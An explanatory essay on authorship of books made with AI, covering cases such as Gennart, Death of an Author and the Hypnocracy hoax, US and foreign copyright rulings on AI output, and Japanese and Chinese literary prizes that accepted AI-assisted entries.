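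In 2021 the book won Zlatá vlna ("Golden Wave"), Slovakia's national poetry prize. Hostová writes in *Yes, and It Sometimes Is Like That, You Embrace Your Existence* that the win came "to the great shock of many". The book discloses that Gennart is a program. Its final part explains how Husárová and Panák made it, and the jacket flap introduces Husárová as Gennart's father and Panák as her mother. Slovak institutions soon treated the program as a poet. LITA, an association of authors, chose Gennart to write its New Year card for 2021, and a Gennart poem appeared on the cover of the Czech edition of *Vogue*.

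Husárová and Schmarcová disagree about what to call the people involved. Husárová writes that Gennart is the author of the text and that she and Panák are Gennart's authors, which she calls "frame authorship". Schmarcová calls the couple "authors of the project" because they edited, selected and combined texts that a network had generated. Although Husárová calls Gennart an author, she says it wants nothing and does not even know that it is writing words. She regards the poems as texts with no intention behind them, so she and Panák had people at public events read them aloud together and left the meaning to the readers.

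### Death of an Author

The Canadian novelist and journalist Stephen Marche decided much more about the text of his book before a model wrote any of it. *Death of an Author*, whose title recalls Barthes's essay, is a short murder mystery. The audio company Pushkin Industries commissioned it and released it in May 2023 under the name Aidan Marchine.

Marche describes how he wrote the novella in *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip Hop*. For example, he told ChatGPT to write an article in the style of the *Toronto Star* about the murder of Peggy Firmin, a Canadian writer, on a bridge on the Leslie Street Spit on 14 August, with no witnesses. He then pasted almost every passage into Sudowrite, a program for reworking prose, and told it to make the passage "more active" or "more conversational". He also used Cohere for figurative language, according to *AI Book review*, a reader's blog post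 about the novella.

In that example, Marche supplied the victim, the place, the date, the lack of witnesses and the newspaper style. ChatGPT wrote the sentences, and Sudowrite changed them in a direction Marche chose. He has stressed that prompts need to be specific, and in an interview with The Creative Penn (2023), a podcast for writers, he said that people with writing experience have an advantage because they know what they want.

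Publicity for Pushkin Industries' *Death of an Author* (2023) gave AI 95% of the credit, but that figure has had two meanings, neither of which measures how much Marche decided. In the announcement, AI wrote 95% of the mystery and Marche's 5% was the outline and the prompts. Most of that material isn't in the finished book, so by this account the models might have supplied every word of the story. A review in the NZ Herald reports Marche as saying that machines generated 95% of the book's language, which would leave him one word in twenty.

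Marche told *The New York Times*, "I am the creator of this work, 100 percent," then added that he hadn't created the words. The two remarks are compatible, because he was claiming the plan and the judgement as his own, but not the wording. *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, an essay in *Wired*, however, treats the second remark as a renunciation of authorship, and finds it odd given that the text has Marche's "signature all over it".

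It is less clear whom the pen name refers to. The name blends "Marche" with "machine" and begins with the letters AI. Pushkin's announcement used it for the AI alone, while *Wired* introduced an extract, *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery*, as a work under a "shared pen name". Marche's own name was in the publicity from the start, so readers could tell whom to ask about the book.

The title of Marche's essay compares this kind of writing to hip hop, in which producers can build a track from recordings of other musicians. The comparison suits his method, because a producer can make something distinctive without playing an instrument. It is weaker as a defence of language models, because a producer who samples a record can usually name it and is expected to pay for it, while Marche could not have told anyone which writers' work ChatGPT had drawn on for a sentence.

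The novella did not persuade everyone that careful direction is enough. *AI Book review* calls the book sly about its place in the debate but says the published excerpts had been underwhelming as prose. Marche had mostly supplied the plot and wordplay himself.

### Hypnocracy

The people who made *Výsledky vzniku* and *Death of an Author* explained how the books came about, but readers of *Ipnocrazia*, or *Hypnocracy*, did not learn this until a journalist revealed it. The book reached Italian shops on 15 January 2025, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. Its supposed author was Jianwei Xun, a young philosopher from Hong Kong living in Berlin.

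The book argues that power no longer needs to suppress the truth and can instead control people by "multiplying narratives to the point where any fixed point becomes impossible" (quoted in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, 2026). Its main examples are Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The publisher reprinted the book three times in a month, *Le Figaro* interviewed Xun, and *El País* cited the theory. In February, a speaker presented it at a round table in Cannes on AI and democracy.

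Sabina Minardi, an editor at the Italian magazine *L'Espresso*, uncovered the hoax by questioning the writing and trying to contact Xun, according to El Austral de Osorno's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025). On 4 April she revealed that Xun did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and a founder of the book's publisher, Tlon, had created Xun with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The book had listed Colamedici only as its translator (Limón, *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, *El País*, 2025). Somebody must also have written or generated Xun's answers to *Le Figaro*.

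Accounts of who wrote the book differ. Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* credits Colamedici with the idea but says that two AI platforms wrote the text. *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* describes the book as the product of AI and a group of people led by Colamedici. An article in the Italian magazine MOW names Colamedici as the real author, on the grounds that AI cannot yet think. That claim concerns who had the ideas, and it could be true even if a model wrote every sentence. None of these accounts shows how much of the wording came from the models.

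Colamedici defended the invented author as a demonstration of the book's subject, how stories manufacture reality, because readers had believed the author was real. He also defended his use of AI in an interview with *Philosophie magazine*, which Lacroix (2025) published as *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts* ("AI is an extraordinarily powerful tool for constructing concepts"). The magazine was so struck by the book's origin and reception that it bought the French rights.

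The critic Cooley (2025) points out that the book's argument undermines confidence in any media report, yet relies on readers to take "Trump" and "Musk" as the names of real people who are responsible for the situation. Readers had made the same assumption about "Jianwei Xun", which Cooley thinks explains the scandal. Cooley also notes that people seemed more disturbed by a false author than by an attack on the possibility of establishing the truth.

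The writer in MOW replies that a thesis is no worse because its author doesn't exist, and suggests thinking of Xun as a collective, like Luther Blissett, a name that many Italian activists and artists shared in the 1990s. The first point is right about arguments that readers can check. It is less convincing about anything they accepted on trust, and a false biography encourages trust. The comparison with Blissett also leaves out the translator's credit. Calling the book's maker its translator does more than conceal who wrote it, as a pen name would, because it also misstates how the book came to exist.

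The demonstration proves less than Colamedici hoped. It usefully shows that newspapers and conference organisers will accept a plausible philosopher without checking, but not that political power works in this way. Minardi was also able to establish the facts by ordinary reporting, less than three months after the book reached the shops.

Later in 2025, after the exposure, *Purple Magazine* printed an essay, *hypnocracy*, under Xun's byline, with a note that Colamedici and language models had created Xun. The name still groups texts together, which is part of Foucault's author function, though readers now know it does not belong to a person.

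### Which roles the makers filled

Of the four roles that "author" covers, producing the words is the one Husárová and Panák have the weakest claim to, since they mostly corrected endings. But they meant something by the book as a whole. They chose its themes and order, and Husárová can explain why a poem is there, even if she never had its lines in mind. They also answered for the book in an afterword, interviews and articles. Formal credit went to Gennart, the name in the prize announcement, but the Slovak Literary Centre's page about her, *Zuzana Husárová*, also lists the award. Any money the book earned went to people, since a program cannot spend it.

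Marche also wrote few of the words, but he has a much better claim to have meant them. He decided what each passage had to tell the reader and had it reworked until he was satisfied. Despite the pseudonym, he publicly took credit and responsibility for the novella under his own name. He is much like the footballer with a ghostwriter, except that he used software and planned the story as a novelist would.

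It is uncertain how much of the book Colamedici worded himself. He planned it and went on defending its ideas, so he probably meant its argument, whoever or whatever phrased it. As a founder of Tlon, the publishing house, he could profit from the sales, while the philosophy was credited to Xun. He did not openly answer for the book as its author until Minardi had found him out. Anyone with a legal complaint could have taken it to Tlon from the start, but readers could not challenge Xun on the philosophy because Xun did not exist.

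## A novel registered in part: who counts as the author in copyright law

Readers may keep disagreeing about who wrote *Hypnocracy*, but copyright law requires a definite answer because the rights in a book initially belong to its author. In the United States, copyright exists as soon as someone writes a work down, but an American owner generally must apply to register it with the Copyright Office before suing anyone who copies it.

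In October 2023 Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, applied to the US Copyright Office to register *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel drawn from her life. She had used ChatGPT extensively to write it and had self-published it on Amazon as Ellen Rae. The Office generally requires applicants to exclude machine-generated material from their claims, and Shupe wanted to force it to abandon that policy. She told a journalist that she had "fired a nuke" at the Office, according to Ars Technica's *Author granted copyright over book with AI-generated text* (2024). The Office rejected her application a week later, but registered the book in April 2024 after she appealed.

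But the policy remained in place. In wording quoted on the blog Kip Currier Copyright, the Office recognised Shupe as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence", but not of the text itself.

The Office had made a similar compromise in February 2023 over *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. According to the Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, the registration covered the human-written words and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. In Shupe's novel, the prose was generated. An earlier precedent came in 1997, when a federal appeals court considered a book whose text supposedly came from spiritual beings and held that copyright covered the compilation but not the divine messages.

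### What a copier could take

Suppose a novelist asks a model for dozens of sentences about a family waiting for a fishing boat. The novelist keeps six of them, changes nothing and puts them in this order:

> My mother ironed his shirt on Monday. A man on the radio read out the names of the boats that had reached harbour. She ironed it again on Tuesday. Nobody in the shop asked us anything. The dog slept against the front door. By Friday the collar had begun to shine.

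Under a registration like Shupe's, copyright protects the choice of these six sentences and their order. The order matters because the last sentence means little until the reader has seen the shirt ironed twice. Another writer could still use "The dog slept against the front door" in a different novel, or scatter two or three of the sentences through a new chapter. Copyright never protects ideas, so anyone could write about a mother who keeps ironing a missing man's shirt, whoever wrote the original. But the other writer could not reprint the whole passage, probably not even with one adjective changed.

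*Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the example of an anthology editor, who can hold copyright in the order of the stories without having rights in any of them. IP Update's *Ownership of compilation doesn’t mean ownership of individual copyrights* reports that a federal appeals court applied the same principle to the writings of the therapist Frederick Perls. Each story in an ordinary anthology may still belong to someone else, but nobody owns the model's sentences, so nobody can object when someone copies one.

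Six sentences in chronological order may be too little to protect. The Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, and a court might find this arrangement too obvious. A whole novel contains thousands of such choices, so Shupe's registration should be enough to stop someone from selling copies of *AI Machinations*. It would be harder to stop someone who cut a third of the paragraphs and rearranged the rest into a different book, though that person would have little defence if a human had written the paragraphs.

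Rewriting generated text gives the novelist more protection. If the novelist wrote the line about the collar to replace a weak generated one, copyright covers it like any other human sentence. Coral Hart's proofreader does some rewriting, so parts of those romances may have ordinary protection, though a copier cannot tell which parts from the printed page.

### Only a human can be the author

The Office would not recognise Shupe as the author of the text because of the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only what a human created. The US Constitution allows Congress to give "authors" exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time, and the Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship". The Act does not define "author", but every court to consider the question has taken the word to mean a person. Courts have rejected copyright claims for photographs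 taken by a monkey and for a wildflower garden.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the rule directly. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he described as "Created autonomously by machine". According to *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, he listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner of the copyright. The Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

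The federal appeals court in Washington agreed on 18 March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) concluded that the 1976 Act requires a human being to author a work "in the first instance". The court relied on other provisions of the Act that make little sense for a program. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, certain rights can pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. An application has to give the author's nationality or domicile.

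This is a strong argument about what Congress enacted. The judges didn't address the philosophical question of whether a machine could mean what it writes, and they didn't need to.

Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reason. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but it is not a Supreme Court precedent. Thaler had said that he played no part in generating the picture, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must do to count as an author. In his petition, quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, he asked only about works "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", whereas Shupe and Stephen Marche both contributed a good deal.

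### Why the Office thinks prompts are not enough

The Office addressed that question in its 2025 report, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. Its main reason is the distinction between an idea and its expression. Someone who asks for "a sad story about a lighthouse" supplies an idea, and the model generates the words, which are a large part of a story's expression.

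The U.S. Copyright Office relied on cases about people who hire others. In one, a charity had the idea for a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court held that this did not make the charity an author. In another, a man who directed a printer to combine several maps was the author, because he had specified the result so closely that the printer only had to transcribe it. A model that turns an outline into a chapter does much more than transcribe.

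As an experiment, the Office also asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of photographic terms. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" the prompt requested. It supplied the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt left open, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

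The Office took both the gaps and the variation as signs that the user lacks control. The variation is weaker evidence, because some systems let the user fix the number that starts the random process, and the same prompt then produces nearly the same output every time. Even then, the user hasn't decided what breed the cat will be, and the Office accepts that control matters more than predictability.

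It also denies that persistence makes a difference, comparing hundreds of prompt revisions to "re-rolling" the dice and then accepting one of the results. The effort does not count because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright depends on originality, not hard work.

Some commenters defended what lawyers call authorship by adoption, in which a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it. The theory comes from a 1951 ruling about engravings of old paintings. The judges imagined a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder, and said the copyist could adopt the accidental variation. Unlike someone prompting an AI, though, the copyist was holding the tool. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that a customer who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery does not become its author.

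Under this rule, writers can still ask a model for ideas or an outline without affecting copyright in a book they then compose. They also keep the rights in any of their own work that remains visible in the model's output. The Office applied this principle to *Rose Enigma*, an image an artist made by feeding a hand-drawn picture into an AI system. It registered what was still recognisable from the drawing and excluded the realistic lighting and depth the system had added.

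A writer who has a model turn a first-person story into the third person should benefit in the same way. Hart might too if a distinctive sequence of scenes from one of her outlines survives in the finished novel, because she could argue that the sequence is her own expression.

Shupe raised a different problem in a comment to the Office in October 2023, describing how generative AI had helped her create despite her disabilities. The Office replied to such comments that the same standard applies to everyone, and that disabled artists can use AI to convey their own expression without losing copyright. It had registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech is limited after a stroke. Another singer performed the song, and a specially built model converted the performance into Travis's voice. This answer works for a writer who dictates a paragraph and has software tidy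 it up, but someone whose disability makes it hard to compose sentences at all may end up with rights only in the arrangement of the text.

Another argument was economic. Copyright exists to give people an incentive to create, which a program doesn't need. The Office worried that protecting generated works would help them crowd out human ones, and it recommended no new law.

### The case for the person who prompts

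The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author of a model's output if their instructions are detailed enough that the output reflects their own conception. Photography provides the best support for their view. In 1884 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a photograph was merely the product of a machine, because the photographer had arranged the sitter's pose, costume and expression. Photographers today can get copyright for much less, such as a holiday snapshot of a wood full of leaves they never looked at. It seems odd that a moment spent choosing an angle is enough for copyright in a snapshot when a week of careful prompting isn't enough for copyright in a story.

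A commentary in the National Law Review makes a related objection, that many artists work by trial and error and keep the accidents they like, as Jackson Pollock did with thrown paint. The Office answers that Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers and moved his own body to place the paint, much as a photographer sets the angle and exposure. In its view, an author may leave something to chance but must be mainly responsible for carrying out the idea.

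The Office contrasts AI with a human artist, whom the client can oversee and direct. But Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* points out that the Office never clearly explains why a user with enough influence over the result is not also directing the process.

The comparison with dice is also too simple. It fits a user who keeps resubmitting the same prompt, but not a novelist who finds a draft of the ironing passage sentimental and tells the model that nobody may mention grief and that the shirt must appear three times. Each of these instructions is closer to loading the dice than to rolling them again, because it makes some sentences much more likely and others much less so.

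Even so, this novelist decided on the tone and the shirt, but the wording "begun to shine" rather than "gone glossy" came from the model. Word choices like this make up much of what copyright protects in prose. The Office's position therefore seems right for prompts that describe a scene, but less so as the instructions get closer to dictation, because a user who tells the model to replace one particular word with another has written that word.

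The Copyright Office judges case by case the use of tools that let a user mark a passage and request specific changes, such as ChatGPT's "canvas". It also accepts that users may one day control a system so closely that its contribution becomes mechanical. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works* (2025) predicts that the Office will become more willing to register partly generated works as the tools improve. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made using AI, up from hundreds a year earlier.

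### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal court in Colorado, is the main test of whether extensive prompting makes someone an author. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that attracted national news coverage in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he made it. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney generated four candidate images each time. He chose one, asked for variations and picked the version he wanted. He then touched it up in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software.

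The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused registration. Allen argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he already had in mind, according to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*. He asked the court in August 2025 to rule in his favour without a trial, and the Office asked for the same in its own favour in January 2026. The timeline on Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* listed no ruling at the end of August 2026, so the case appears to be undecided.

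A decision in Allen's case may settle less than writers hope. Allen described the kinds of instruction his prompts contained but would not show the prompts to the Office, so the court cannot compare them with the image. Writing 624 prompts shows persistence, but not how much of the picture he specified. The judge must also rely on the evidence the Office had, and will overturn its factual findings only if they lack substantial support. If Allen loses, another applicant could present a complete record of prompts and drafts and argue that the facts are different.

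### Britain, China and Japan

In Britain, a computer-generated work can have an author in law even if no human wrote it. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts fifty years from the year the work is made. For a generated novel, the obvious candidate is the person who planned the book and ran the prompts, but the company that built the model also made some necessary arrangements.

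Parliament passed the Act long before generative AI. When Britain's Intellectual Property Office reviewed the provision in 2022, it found no case that applied the rule to AI and kept it for the time being. In December 2024 the government opened another consultation, which again included questions about computer-generated works.

Chinese law, like American law, requires a human author, but a Chinese court reached the opposite result about prompts. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of an image he had generated with Stable Diffusion. He had selected more than 150 prompts and adjusted the results, and the court regarded these choices as his "intellectual achievements" and as personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

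Both countries' decisions depend on what the user did, but the Beijing court credited the user's choices in writing the prompts, while the US Copyright Office looks at who controlled how the idea was expressed. Japan's official 2024 guidance is more open to the Beijing court's approach. It lists four factors: the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs, and any later corrections by a person. The US Copyright Office gives the first three little weight by themselves.

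### The owner and the writer

Copyright can be transferred, unlike authorship in the literary sense. Wordsworth is still the author of the poem on the beach, though his copyrights expired long ago. American law even treats a company as the author of what its employees write as part of their jobs. The footballer can own the copyright in a memoir because the ghostwriter had rights to sign over. Hart cannot get the copyright in a model's sentences this way, because the model had no rights to transfer.

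The American rule deals almost entirely with one of the four roles that "author" covers, producing the words. Shupe's novel tells a version of her own life, and she published it and fought for it. A reader could reasonably call her its author for those reasons, but none of them gives her copyright in a sentence that ChatGPT composed. The British rule can treat someone as the author even if they neither wrote the words nor meant anything by them.

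A prize jury therefore can't find out who wrote a book by asking who owns it. A registration also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, which is what certification marks for human-written books are meant to show. The Office depends largely on what applicants tell it. When Allen applied in September 2022, before the Office issued its guidance on disclosing AI, he named himself as the sole author and did not mention Midjourney. The Office found out because the image had been in the news.

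## Prizes that accepted AI use: Hoshi Shinichi, Akutagawa, Jiangsu and Pascal

Organisers who allow AI in a literary prize do not have to establish that a person wrote every sentence of the winning work, but they must still decide what they are rewarding. One entrant may have asked a model for a single name and another for a complete draft. Few prizes have allowed AI. In October 2025 the novelist and judge Ran Satomi thought only a tiny number of literary prizes in Japan permitted generative AI. Satomi also expected its use in fiction to become common soon, and suspected it might be already.

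### The Hoshi Shinichi Award

The Hoshi award has accepted entries written by machines since its first round in 2013, when no machine could write a competitive one. The science fiction writer Motoko Arai, who judged that round and is a judge again in 2026, recalls on Nikkei's site for the award that AI-written fiction was only a dream at the time.

The award is named after Shinichi Hoshi, who wrote more than a thousand very short stories, and is given for scientific imagination in any form or genre. *The Hoshi Awards*, on Shinichi Hoshi's official website, lists astronauts, a Nobel laureate and an MIT professor among past judges. Arai was surprised by how differently such people assessed a story from the novelists, editors and critics who usually judge fiction. A jury that mainly wants a striking idea has less reason to worry about who phrased it, although a model can supply ideas as well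 as phrasing.

The first well-known machine entry came in 2016 from a team led by Hitoshi Matsubara of Future University Hakodate. Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission to Nikkei's "Seiichi Hoshi Award"* (2016) gives the team's name as the "Whimsical Artificial Intelligence Project: I Am a Writer". Its most famous story, "The Day a Computer Writes a Novel", is about a computer that becomes so absorbed in writing that it stops working for people. Scroll.in's *Novel written by Artificial Intelligence program passes first round of contest* reported that the team's work passed the first round but did not win.

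The program did much less than that title suggests. People chose the plot and the gender of the characters, then gave the program a menu of words and sentences to assemble the text from. Suppose the menu for an opening offers three kinds of weather and two rooms. The program might pick rain and an empty office, and later sentences must agree with those choices. It can produce combinations that its makers never read, but they supplied every piece. A language model doesn't work from such a menu and can produce sentences that nobody prepared.

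Satoshi Sato, an engineer at Nagoya University who worked on the text generation, wrote an essay with the same title as the story, *コンピュータが小説を書く日*. In it, Sato presents the work as a small step towards finding out whether a computer can ever handle language as well as people do. Sato's group was also building programs to take university entrance examinations, and found that the hardest part was understanding the questions.

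Six years later Kamome Ashizawa became the first writer to win a Hoshi prize with a story made using AI. Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Deepens Over Japan ChatGPT Literature Award Win* reported calls for a ban on such entries and said an American science fiction monthly had stopped taking submissions to keep out machine-written stories. The headline is wrong to mention ChatGPT, because Ashizawa won in early 2022 and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November.

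It also gives a misleading idea of the story. By Yu's account, Ashizawa made 101 stories in three weeks. A hundred were mostly machine-generated, but the winner, "Are You There?", was mostly Ashizawa's own writing with a little help from AI. The result doesn't support the fear that a machine had beaten the writers, though a single case can't show that the judges preferred human sentences.

### The rules and the 491 entries

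By the thirteenth round, which took entries from July to October 2025, Nikkei's rules dealt with several problems that AI creates. An entrant that wasn't human needed a guardian or agent, and the Japanese word used for "guardian", *hogosha*, is the usual one for a child's parent. Each person could enter only one story, so someone working at Ashizawa's pace would have had to choose the best of the hundred instead of leaving the choice to the award's readers. Entrants could not correct or replace a story after submitting it. The limit was 10,000 Japanese characters, roughly 4,000 to 5,000 words in English, which gives a model little opportunity to contradict earlier details such as a character's scar.

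Nikkei may also cancel an award and withdraw the story from its e-book if it discovers a copyright infringement, even an unintentional one. This risk is greater for writers who use AI, because a model can reproduce a passage from its training data and a writer who has never read the original would not recognise it. The guide to the round refers entrants who use generative AI to separate conditions on the award's website.

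Nikkei must depend largely on what writers tell it about their methods, because readers can't tell from a story where a detail such as the name of a disease came from. For the thirteenth round, Nikkei counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly created by AI, or 23%, up from 93 of 1,657, or about 6%, the year before. Entries it did not count as AI-assisted rose by only 52, so AI-assisted stories accounted for almost nine-tenths of the increase in total entries.

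The total was still at the low end of the award's usual range, about 2,000 to 3,000 entries a year according to Shinichi Hoshi's official website. By comparison, Hayakawa's science fiction contest received two and a half times its usual number in 2026. Nikkei may have avoided a similar surge by limiting each entrant to one story. Part of the rise in AI-assisted entries could come from writers becoming more willing to admit using AI.

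### Three winners who used AI

Nikkei announced the results on 20 February 2026. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the winner of the one-million-yen grand prize. Matsubara was on the six-member jury, ten years after the contest had turned down the story by his team's program.

*Genome Tower*, the grand prize winner, is told in electronic letters from a virus engineer to a former teacher. The engineer has developed a drug that eradicates every virus and gives it to a beloved wife to save her life, but something unexpected happens to her. The engineer remembers their conversations about parasites and selfish genes, and a private confession turns into a question about the human race. AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease, and a friend who had suggested that name to Shamizui would not have been called a co-author.

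Rino Takinouchi used AI much more heavily for "Erinnerung". According to Yu, ChatGPT produced the initial material, which had confused pronouns, some dated phrases and faulty logic. Takinouchi corrected these faults, changed the title and the ending, and added material about CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool. The corrections resemble the work of Coral Hart's proofreader. The new ending is a bigger contribution because it can change the purpose of the earlier scenes.

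En Shijima, who won with "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.", said that working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. Yu takes this to mean that the model generated a good deal of the story, which is plausible, but the remark doesn't show how much. Shijima seems to have chosen among sentences that a machine wrote, the reverse of Matsubara's 2016 experiment, in which people wrote the sentences and a program chose among them. Choosing hardly made the program an author, because it had no view of what the story was for. Shijima could reject a sentence for spoiling the story, so Shijima's choosing has a much better claim to be authorship.

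Nikkei's category covers all three stories, and perhaps some with no generated wording. In the previous round, the organisers classed Toh Katagiri's "The Last Painter" as AI-assisted without explaining why, and it won an excellence award. A fellow finalist says Katagiri told the group that every sentence was Katagiri's own. Even if this second-hand account is accurate, the classification could be right if a model helped with the idea or the research. So 491 is the number of entries that involved AI in some way, which gives little indication of how much machine-written prose the judges read.

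The results are only weak evidence that AI helps people win. If the organisers had picked four winners by lot from all 2,107 entries, the chance that at least three would be AI-assisted was about 4%. But the 491 AI-assisted entries include those in the junior division, and the share in the general division may have been higher. If it was 40%, because some adults used AI without saying so, the chance rises to 18%. Organisers are also likely to learn more about a winner's methods than about other entrants'. And the name of the disease was surely not what made *Genome Tower* the best story.

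### Rie Kudan and the Akutagawa Prize

The Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most prestigious award for new writers, goes to work already published in literary magazines, so there is no entry form on which a writer could declare the use of AI. The prize had no rule against AI in January 2024, when Rie Kudan won it for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. In the novel, an architect designs a comfortable high-rise prison in the middle of Tokyo at a time when people consult generative AI about almost everything.

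Kudan told reporters after her win that she had used ChatGPT, and estimated that about 5% of the novel had come from it. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* stated as fact that generative AI wrote 5% of the book. According to Yu, Kudan later gave a much smaller figure, about one page out of 143. That is 0.7%, while 5% would have been about seven pages. Both figures are her own, and nobody else seems to have measured the text. The second is probably closer, because she gave the first off the cuff and had reason to check it once it had been widely reported.

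Where the generated text appears in the novel matters more than how much of it there is. A character questions a chatbot, and Kudan used ChatGPT's output for the replies instead of imitating a chatbot's smooth, cautious manner herself. A novelist can likewise copy down a real station announcement, and nobody would say that the railway company had written part of the novel.

The comparison also helps show who means the words. A reader of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT meant anything by its replies, because Kudan meant something by including them, and her meaning may be quite different from their literal meaning. If a reply is bland, the blandness can be the point of the scene. Takinouchi's case is different because the generated prose, once corrected, became the story's narration. When it describes a room, the reader is supposed to accept the description as part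 of the story and not notice that it sounds like a chatbot.

Yana Vagner used AI much as Kudan did, for the climate reports in "30–70", but she printed the prompt in the story's opening. Although Kudan's readers could see that a chatbot was speaking, they did not know that a real one had supplied material for its lines. This is a small omission in a novel, since novelists seldom say which of their characters' speeches they overheard, though it would be a larger one if chatbot material filled half the book.

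Kudan kept the prize. She had broken no rule and had voluntarily disclosed her method. The novelist Keiichiro Hirano, one of the judges, wrote on social media that people had misunderstood the case, because generative AI is one of the book's subjects. He expected other uses of AI to cause problems for prizes, but did not think this one did. Organisers of other awards in Japan still began to reconsider their terms.

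Hirano's defence would not cover every novel that is 0.7% AI-generated. Suppose a model wrote the last page of a book, and that page revealed that the narrator had died in chapter one. The share would be the same as in Kudan's novel, but the model would have supplied the twist that the whole story depends on. A rule that allowed up to, say, 5% generated text would treat the two books alike.

### Shen Yang and the contest in Jiangsu

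Unlike in the Hoshi and Akutagawa prizes, one judge in a contest in the Chinese province of Jiangsu knew that an entry was machine-made and did not tell the others. Shen Yang, a professor of journalism at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won a second prize there in 2023 with *The Land of Machine Memories*. The work was a short excerpt, and its prize was one of many awarded in the provincial contest, which was for popular science and science fiction. Many reports wrongly described the work as an AI novel that had won a national literary prize.

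*AI wins literary prize?* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects the details from Chinese and English news reports. Shen needed about three hours and 66 prompts to produce a draft of more than 40,000 characters. Fu Changyi, one of the judges, encouraged Shen to submit an excerpt of nearly 6,000 characters. Fu did not tell the other judges where it came from because he wanted to see what they thought of it. According to Yu, the model produced the prose, the title, the illustrations and even the pen name, QuartZen.

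The prompts show that Shen had to steer the model a lot. When asked to rewrite a passage in Kafka's style, the model wrote that a woman stood "like a character in Kafka's works". The remedy was to add an instruction not to use the word "Kafka". Jonathan Smith, a reader who commented on the post, found that many prompts asked for the next numbered paragraph, strictly following the outline, while others demanded something wildly creative. When asked for an astonishing ending, the model had the heroine wake in a hospital bed, surrounded by friends and family, and learn that everything was a simulation.

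Shen therefore contributed the outline, the corrections and the decision about when to stop. Somebody also had to choose which 6,000 characters to enter, about a seventh of the draft. The entry could leave out a weak chapter, which would not have been possible in a contest for whole novels.

Shen's second prize was less selective than it sounds. Of nearly 200 entries, six won grand prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes, so about one in five won second prize or better. Those four levels add up to 65 awards, but Yu puts the total at 90, so there were probably lesser awards as well, and nearly half of all entrants won something.

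A strength of Fu's test was that most of the judges had no reason to mark the story down for being made by AI, but it involved only one story. A randomly chosen entry would have had a one-in-five chance of winning second prize or better, so Shen's excerpt may have been no better than average. Fu was also a judge and knew that AI had made the story. Philip Hand, another reader of Language Log, looked at the Chinese text and thought the style was poor, like a clumsy translation, but he noted that a lot of Chinese pulp fiction reads that way. Nothing in it struck him as inhuman. The contest showed that Shen's excerpt could pass for one of the better entries in a competition that gave out many prizes.

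It is also debatable whether Fu should have done this. The other entrants had agreed to compete for an award, and nobody had told them that they were also the comparison group in a test. Because the contest gave so many prizes, Shen's win may not have harmed anyone much. A judge who secretly invited a generated entry to a contest with one winner and a publishing contract would be much more at fault.

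### The Prix Pascal

The Prix Pascal, which opened in France in October 2026, is for works that an author has written with AI. Three technology entrepreneurs, Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentré, founded it. They announced it while people in French publishing were arguing about an accusation that a prize-winning novelist had used AI, and while the organisers of other prizes were rewriting their rules to exclude AI-generated text. They named it after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wrote the *Pensées* and built a calculating machine.

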